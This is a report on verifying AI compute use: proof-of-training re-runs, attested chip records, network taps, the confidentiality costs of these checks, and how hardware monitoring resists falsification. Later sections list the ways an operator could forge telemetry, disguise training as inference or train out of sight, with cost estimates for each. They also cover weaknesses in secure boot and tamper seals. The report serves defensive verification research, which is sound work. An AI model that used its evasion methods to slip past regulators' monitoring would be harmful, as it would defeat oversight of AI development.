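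Several parts of the proposal remain unsolved. Firmware can copy a chip's memory but can't identify which bytes are weights. Shavit suggests saving the compiled program too, so that the verifier can compare it with the operator's source code and work out where the weights were. In 2023, Shavit also found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish neural network training from exempt work such as climate modelling. Later work on classifiers helps with this, but the classifiers make errors.

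The verifier also needs confidence that an operator can't invent a second transcript that leads to the same weights. The check in step 4 comes from proof-of-learning, Jia and colleagues' 2021 method for proving who trained a model. Other researchers later found ways to fake such proofs. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, since the operator knows the true transcript and might spend more computation on a forgery than on the original run.

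One defence is to make the operator commit to the data and settings before training starts, when nobody can know which weights the snapshots will capture. This is hard to extend to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during the run.

An operator could move a run to different chips partway through and pass off the second half as a new run. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to begin with random weights produced by a known generator from a short seed. Fine-tuning would need an exception because it begins with trained weights. The verifier could instead ask for the earlier model's transcript, but a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may not have it.

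### How much to re-run

Repeating the whole run would double the computation required, so the verifier repeats a random sample of segments. If the operator falsified 5% of the segments, checking 60 would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. The same check would have only about a 6% chance of finding prohibited data hidden in 0.1% of the segments.

Shorter segments take less computation to check but require more storage. If a run of 10^26 operations has 1,000 segments, checking 60 of them takes 6 × 10^24 operations, more than half the EU's threshold for a whole model. With 10,000 segments, checking 60 takes 0.6% of the run's computation, but the operator has to store 10,000 checkpoints. For a model with 800 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each, the weights alone would take up 16 petabytes.

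When a training segment is repeated, the result never exactly matches the original, because small differences between chips accumulate with every step. The verifier therefore has to allow some difference, and an operator could try to hide changes within that allowance. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests for code and data designed to fool partial re-running.

### Attested records and recomputed traffic

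A chip could also sign a record of what it ran. Chips in confidential computing mode can already attest to their firmware, and the same method could cover a hash of the program they run. For example, according to Ansari's hardware review, an operator might use this to prove that it ran a particular safety evaluation, didn't train on a prohibited dataset or kept a run under a threshold.

A hash identifies a file but doesn't describe its contents. If the attested program reads its training data from storage, the record must also include a hash of the data, and somebody has to examine both the program and the data to know what the hashes identify. The record must also cover every chip in the run. Ansari, relying on a 2025 report, writes that confidential computing on GPUs didn't yet support jobs that span several GPUs.

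Cankaya's working paper aims to identify every forward pass, including which hardware ran it and when, using network taps and recomputed samples instead of the AI chips. Cankaya prefers a model's input and output text as evidence because it is the most meaningful. That text is also the only evidence here that bears directly on what the model is used for. Chip readings look the same whether a permitted model drafts emails or runs a fraud campaign, but the prompts and answers differ.

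Two slightly different models can give the same answer to the same prompt, so matching text doesn't prove that the declared model produced it. Cankaya suggests also recording hashes of intermediate results. Recomputation on other machines then has to reproduce those results despite small differences between chips. Baker and colleagues also list as an open problem how to use the data exchanged between a cluster's chips to check that the cluster ran only what its operator claimed.

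### What the checks cost in confidentiality

Each of these methods depends on the material an AI company guards most closely. Shavit proposes that the operator hand over only hashes at first and load the real data, settings and weights into the trusted cluster later. The cluster has no outside connection and reports only whether the checks succeeded.

This requires both sides to trust the same machines. Cankaya assumes that rival states won't, and proposes that each side repeat the calculations on its own equipment and compare the results. The sealed environment would then release only an answer in a format both sides had agreed on beforehand.

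The operator also has to keep the evidence for as long as the verifier might ask for it. For a training run, the evidence is checkpoints and data that would be valuable to a thief. For inference, it is customers' conversations, and *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs.

A hash might fail to match because the operator cheated or because of an ordinary error, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a series of steps for investigating mismatches, each disclosing more than the last. Every false alarm could then expose some of an honest operator's secrets, so an agreement would need a low error rate to protect confidentiality as well as to be fair.

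### What researchers had shown by 2026

The experiments with telemetry and power sensors do not identify a model. Baker and colleagues describe a further stage, in which the verifier establishes which models, data and code an operator used and then tests them. Their report outlines a plausible solution to each obstacle, but researchers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

In April 2026, Ansari rated both attested workloads and proof-of-training "requires R&D". For recomputed traffic, the closest thing to a demonstration is the one-rack pilot that Amodo says it is building.

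Methods for overseeing inference are further along commercially. *Beyond Training* finds that 15 of 20 have a technical basis already in production, but that none is adequate against a technically advanced state that runs the models itself. One author assigned the ratings. A second person re-rated seven of the methods and agreed exactly on five.

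## Whether an owner can falsify the readings, and at what cost

Most of the error rates in the earlier sections assume that the sensors recorded what the chips did. An operator with something to hide can send false reports from a sensor it controls, change how the chips carry out the work so that an accurate reading looks harmless, or do the work where no sensor covers it. O'Gara and colleagues list attacks of each type: tampering with meters, adding irrelevant computation, and spreading work over several data centres or providers.

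Extending software that forges readings to another thousand chips costs almost nothing. Disguising the work uses extra resources on every chip for as long as the run lasts. To work out of sight, the operator has to buy and house chips without anyone noticing.

| Layer | False reports | Disguised work | Work out of sight | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Forged or replayed telemetry | Real work reshaped to look permitted | Chips that nobody monitors | A power meter the verifier owns; declared work that runs oddly slowly |
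| Network | Altered counters and flow records | Rarer exchanges, or padding traffic | Links that no tap covers | Taps, cable inspections, re-running sampled traffic |
| Power supply | Altered readings from the operator's own meter | Uneven steps, or storage that flattens the load | A supply that bypasses the meter | A second meter nearer the chips; the utility's records |
| Scheduler | False labels, deleted records | One run split into many jobs | Jobs started outside the scheduler, or at other providers | Chips that draw power when the log shows no job |

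Owners can do all of this. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the host's operating system or hardware, so the tenant can only disguise its work or split it between providers.

### What disguise costs

Developers tune training programs to run fast, so changing one to falsify a sensor's readings usually slows it down or makes the model learn less from the same amount of computation. Two studies have quantified these losses, in different units.

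Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a probe around one GPU's supply cable, found that their four disguises cut the number of training tokens processed per second by 28 to 69%. Kimpson and colleagues found that hiding from a building's meter took 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same result. A cut in speed converts to extra machine time like this:

extra time = cut ÷ (1 − cut)

A 28% cut means 39% more time, and a 69% cut means about 226% more. The two ranges overlap heavily when expressed in the same unit.

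In the cable study, the disguise with the smallest penalty reduced tokens per second by 28% and never fooled the classifier. The one that fooled it most often reduced them by 34 to 69%, depending on the model, because it hid small amounts of training among decoy inference. It also changed only a small fraction of the model's parameters, a drawback that tokens per second don't capture. GPT-OSS 20B, the largest of the four models with published penalties, had the smallest penalty for three of the four disguises. The penalty may therefore shrink as models grow, but GPT-OSS 20B was also the only mixture-of-experts model of the four, so its design may be the reason.

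At the building meter, the only effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step. The chips stay busy, so the operator loses no speed. The loss is in learning, because large steps use data less efficiently. Kimpson and colleagues estimate it with a standard formula for the progress made by one update on a batch of size B:

progress = B ÷ (B + N)

The noise scale, N, is the batch size beyond which more data helps much less. With a batch size of B, progress per unit of data is proportional to 1 ÷ (B + N). In the small test model, N was about 14 units of data and an ordinary step used 8. A step with 64 units makes about 3.5 times less progress per unit than an ordinary step, since (64 + 14) ÷ (8 + 14) is about 3.5.

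One version of the disguise needed 267% more data in the experiment, though the formula had predicted 163%. Another version needed 93% more and hid more of the five-minute traces (73% against 55%), so an operator would have no reason to use the first. The formula also suggests that the extra data needed shrinks when N is large compared with the batch, from 184% at an N of 8 to 53% at an N of 128. On a frontier model, it could be well below 93%.

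Energy storage between the chips and the meter doesn't slow the computation. Kimpson and colleagues list its costs as power electronics sized for the full swing in power draw, wear from charging and discharging once per step, and some energy lost in every cycle. Operators already install storage to protect the grid, so an operator might pay for it anyway.

### Whether the cost would deter anyone

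The run of 32,000 H100s over 90 days uses up about $79 million of the chips' value, assuming a price of $30,000 per H100 (Baker and colleagues) and a lifespan of about three years (O'Gara and colleagues). The table applies the published penalties to this run, although they come from single GPUs and a very small model.

| Published penalty | Extra machine time | Length of the 90-day run | Chip value used up by the extra time |
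|---|---|---|---|
| 28% lower throughput | 39% | 125 days | $31 million |
| 93% more compute | 93% | 174 days | $73 million |
| 69% lower throughput | 226% | 293 days | $178 million |
| 267% more compute | 267% | 330 days | $211 million |

Electricity, buildings and staff would add to this cost. For a company, the delay would probably matter more than the money, since a model that arrives three months late may already be behind its competitors. The company would also risk a fine and the loss of its customers' trust, and its staff would have to keep the secret. Together, these would probably deter a company that wanted to avoid a reporting duty, but they would less reliably deter one that expected a rule to keep it out of the market.

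A state has fewer reasons to stop. It could avoid the delay by buying 93% more chips for about $890 million. O'Gara and colleagues expect that evading such rules could bring large military advantages, and that price would be small by comparison. Rahman and Tajdari call the economics of disguise "unviable at frontier scale", but the published prices don't support this for a state.

The penalty still limits what a cheater can achieve. With the same chips and time, a 93% penalty cuts the useful work to about half, so a cluster that could do 10^26 operations openly could do the equivalent of about 5 × 10^25 in secret. A regulator could allow for this when setting the size at which it investigates an unexplained cluster.

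O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale of three settings from earlier work on secure chips. In the first, attackers spend little and fear discovery. In the second, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and in the third, they don't care who finds out. The cost of disguise matters in the first two settings. In the third, an openly defiant state would cut the sensors' cables, and the verifier would know from the missing readings that something was wrong.

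### What protects a reading

Operators will go to the expense of disguising a workload only if forging the readings is harder. Rahman and Tajdari name three protections their classifier needs against an owner, but they assume these protections rather than build them.

The first is a read path the owner can't alter. The monitoring program has to take its values from somewhere the owner's software can't write to, such as a protected part of the chip's firmware. Current chips don't offer this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* notes that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own activity.

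The readings also have to be signed and fresh, which is the job of attestation. O'Gara and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The chip generates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key in a security module and shares the public one before any measurement.
2. The chip uses the private key to sign each reading.
3. The verifier uses the public key to check that the reading came from that chip and that nobody has changed it.

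The verifier can stop the owner from replaying an old signed reading by sending a new random number each time and requiring the chip to include it in what it signs. Current chips can attest to their firmware but not to how much work they did. A signature also doesn't prove that a reading is accurate. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a security module given corrupted input will process it correctly and still produce a worthless result.

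The monitoring software needs protection too, or the owner could swap in a classifier that labels everything as inference. Secure boot, which is already common, guards against this by having the chip check the signature on its software before running it. But Baker and colleagues report that researchers have broken versions from NVIDIA, Apple and others, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

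Falsification is hard to prevent partly because engineers designed most chip security to protect a user from outsiders, whereas here the user is the possible attacker and has physical access to the chip. NVIDIA says its confidential computing mode does not defend against advanced physical attacks, and researchers have shown low-cost ways to break such protections.

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish four kinds of physical seal that protect against tampering. Tamper-proof seals make tampering impossible for any relevant attacker, tamper-resistant seals raise its cost, tamper-evident seals let an inspector see it, and tamper-respondent seals react to it, for example by erasing keys. A tamper-evident seal is enough if the operator fears discovery and someone inspects the seal.

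Some commercial security modules already erase their keys when someone opens them. Engineers haven't adapted such enclosures to AI chips, which draw hundreds of watts and need to shed the heat through the same walls that keep attackers out. Many electronic defences stop working when the power is off, so a chip may be exposed during shipping. An enclosure that wrongly destroys its keys could also interrupt training, and in a cluster of thousands this would happen regularly even if each enclosure rarely failed.

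The verifier can avoid much of the risk of falsified readings by owning the sensor. A current probe or power meter is far simpler than a GPU and can be attached to chips already installed. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, open design. The operator would scan the devices, take some apart to look for hidden functions, and limit the data they can send out. The verifier would put them in tamper-evident cases and inspect a random sample. If an operator had altered 1% of the devices, inspecting 300 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device.

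The probes exist, but researchers have so far used them only on single GPUs in laboratories. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a real deployment would also need tamper protection and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Kimpson and colleagues assume a tamper-evident meter in their simulations. O'Gara and colleagues favour methods that work with existing hardware, because changing chip designs could take years and manufacturers are meanwhile selling large numbers of chips without those changes.

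### Testing a chip without trusting it

The timed matrix multiplication described earlier is one of several tests in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, from February 2026. An operator can forge a counter but can't return a correct answer before some chip has done the work, so the tests don't depend on trusted readings.

The researchers consider four situations: neither the host computer nor the GPU is trustworthy, the host has a protected area but the GPU doesn't, both run in confidential computing mode, or the host is trustworthy and the GPU isn't. They design for the first, which is the hardest. They built four tests, each of which puts pressure on a different part of the chip:

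| Test | What the GPU has to do | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try random inputs until a scrambling function gives a small enough output | Other use of memory and general-purpose cores |
| Delay function | Square a large number over and over, where each step needs the one before | Other use of the general-purpose cores |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply pairs of 32,768 × 32,768 matrices | Other use of the Tensor Cores |
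| Memory test | Answer questions about a large block of random data stored in its memory | Having moved the data elsewhere to make room |

Checking an answer has to take much less computation than producing it, or the verifier would need as many chips as the operator. For the hash puzzle, the verifier runs the function once on the winning input. For the matrix puzzle, the verifier checks that A × B = C by picking a random list of numbers r and comparing A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes thousands of times less arithmetic than the full multiplication. If r consists of random zeros and ones, a wrong answer passes one check at most half the time, so it passes five at most once in 32 attempts.

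The time a chip takes to solve a hash or matrix puzzle depends heavily on luck, because it might find a solution on its first try or its ten-thousandth. These times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average. Averaging n solutions therefore leaves a relative error of about 1/√n, so the verifier needs around 100 solutions to know the average to within 10%. The delay function takes a much more predictable time, so the verifier gets an answer sooner.

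The researchers ran the hash and delay tests on an NVIDIA T4, an older and smaller data-centre GPU, and the matrix and memory tests on an H100. They compared an otherwise idle chip with one running a language model. On both chips, larger models slowed the puzzles more. On the T4, a 7-billion-parameter model using about 9 gigabytes of memory delayed the hash puzzle more than a 1-billion-parameter model using 2 gigabytes.

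The memory test gave the clearest result. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the H100's fast memory with random data, which can't be compressed. It then sends questions at unpredictable intervals of up to two minutes, each of which requires reading scattered parts of the block. If the operator has moved the block to the host's memory, the chip has to fetch it over the much slower PCIe link. Across 550 measurements, response times in the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds. A 72-billion-parameter model was too big to fit beside the block, so part of the block spilled into the host's memory and the answers slowed visibly. The difference was still visible in tests of remote execution and when the chip had recently read the block.

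The three puzzles have to run continuously, since an operator could otherwise pause its hidden work, answer the puzzles and resume. In ten-minute trials, running them continuously raised power use and noticeably slowed the language models running alongside. The memory test used little power and barely slowed the models, but it takes up three-quarters of an 80-gigabyte chip's memory. It suits chips that are supposed to be idle or run only small models, and would interfere with most ordinary work.

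A slow answer could come from a permitted chatbot. The researchers never ran the tests alongside training, set no alarm thresholds, and measured no false-alarm or missed-detection rates. They present the tests as statistical indicators, not proof.

A fast answer might also have come from another chip. The researchers propose a check based on tiny rounding differences between GPU models, which would expose an answer from a different type of chip. They accept that it can't tell two H100s apart, so an operator with a spare H100 could fool a verifier who wants to know whether a particular one is free.

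### Whether several layers are harder to deceive

Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator would have to evade every layer at once and that the costs would add up. Both claims depend on whether the layers fail separately or together.

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of hidden runs. If their failures have nothing to do with each other, they both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they tend to fail on the same runs, the figure is higher:

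chance that both miss = m² + c × m × (1 − m)

If two detectors each have a 10% chance of missing and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both miss is 1%. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, that chance rises to 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, they always fail together, so the second detector adds nothing.

Chip telemetry and a verifier's power meter show how this works in practice. Take the server with eight H100s that drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle and 7.9 when training:

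| Telemetry | Meter on the server | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.9 kilowatts | The two support each other |
| Idle | 7.9 kilowatts | The telemetry is almost certainly false |
| Busy with inference | 7.9 kilowatts, rising and falling in step with the telemetry | The power readings are probably genuine, but the work could still be disguised training |
| Busy with inference | 7.9 kilowatts, out of step with the telemetry | A replayed recording, or two clocks that disagree |
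| Busy | 1.9 kilowatts | The declared work didn't run, or the chips have a supply that bypasses the meter |

The second row is strong evidence because nothing in the server except the GPUs could explain the reading. The server's rated maximum is 10.2 kilowatts, and the GPUs account for up to 5.6 of that, which leaves 4.6 for everything else. Even with the whole idle draw added, that comes to only about 6.5 kilowatts.

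Smaller disagreements are harder to interpret. In Rahman and Tajdari's smart-plug test, the telemetry was genuine, but the rest of the computer drew far more power than usual in some disguised runs. This was probably because the disguise gave it extra work, so the gap was a clue to disguise and not to forgery. The chips' power sensors can also be off by about 5%. If every sensor in the 32,000-chip cluster erred by that much in the same direction, the discrepancy would be 1.1 megawatts, as much as 1,600 H100s draw at full power.

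Comparing the two readings checks only the reported power. An operator could report its power accurately and forge its memory use, and the meter would not detect the forgery.

The chip's sensor and the meter are nearly independent checks against false reports, as long as the verifier owns the meter and its readings don't pass through the operator's systems. Disguised work affects both in much the same way, because they measure the same electricity. If software fills the quiet part of each training step with pointless arithmetic, both will accurately record a load without the usual dips.

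Pointless arithmetic can mislead a power meter, but it doesn't remove the gradient traffic that a network tap measures. Training that synchronises rarely would cut that traffic, and could also weaken the rhythm at a building's meter because the groups of chips would no longer work in step. None of the studies of telemetry, probes or meters tested one operator against two sensors at once, so the correlation between failures is unknown for every pair of sensors.

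Layers can also share a weakness in how their data is analysed. Rahman and Tajdari's worst case is a developer who infiltrates the regulator and replaces the classifier. If the same office or program analyses the data from every layer, one such breach compromises the readings from all of them.

Whistleblowers and interviews can provide information that another electrical sensor can't, because an engineer who launched a hidden run knows what it was, whatever the power trace looked like. Baker and colleagues point out that whether anyone speaks up depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A small, trusted team could keep a run secret, and disguising the work takes skilled staff but not necessarily many.

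An operator can evade every sensor in a building by training its model in a different building. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction, so that a large number can't disappear into an undeclared site. Forged telemetry and disguised workloads don't affect this check because it doesn't depend on readings from the chips.
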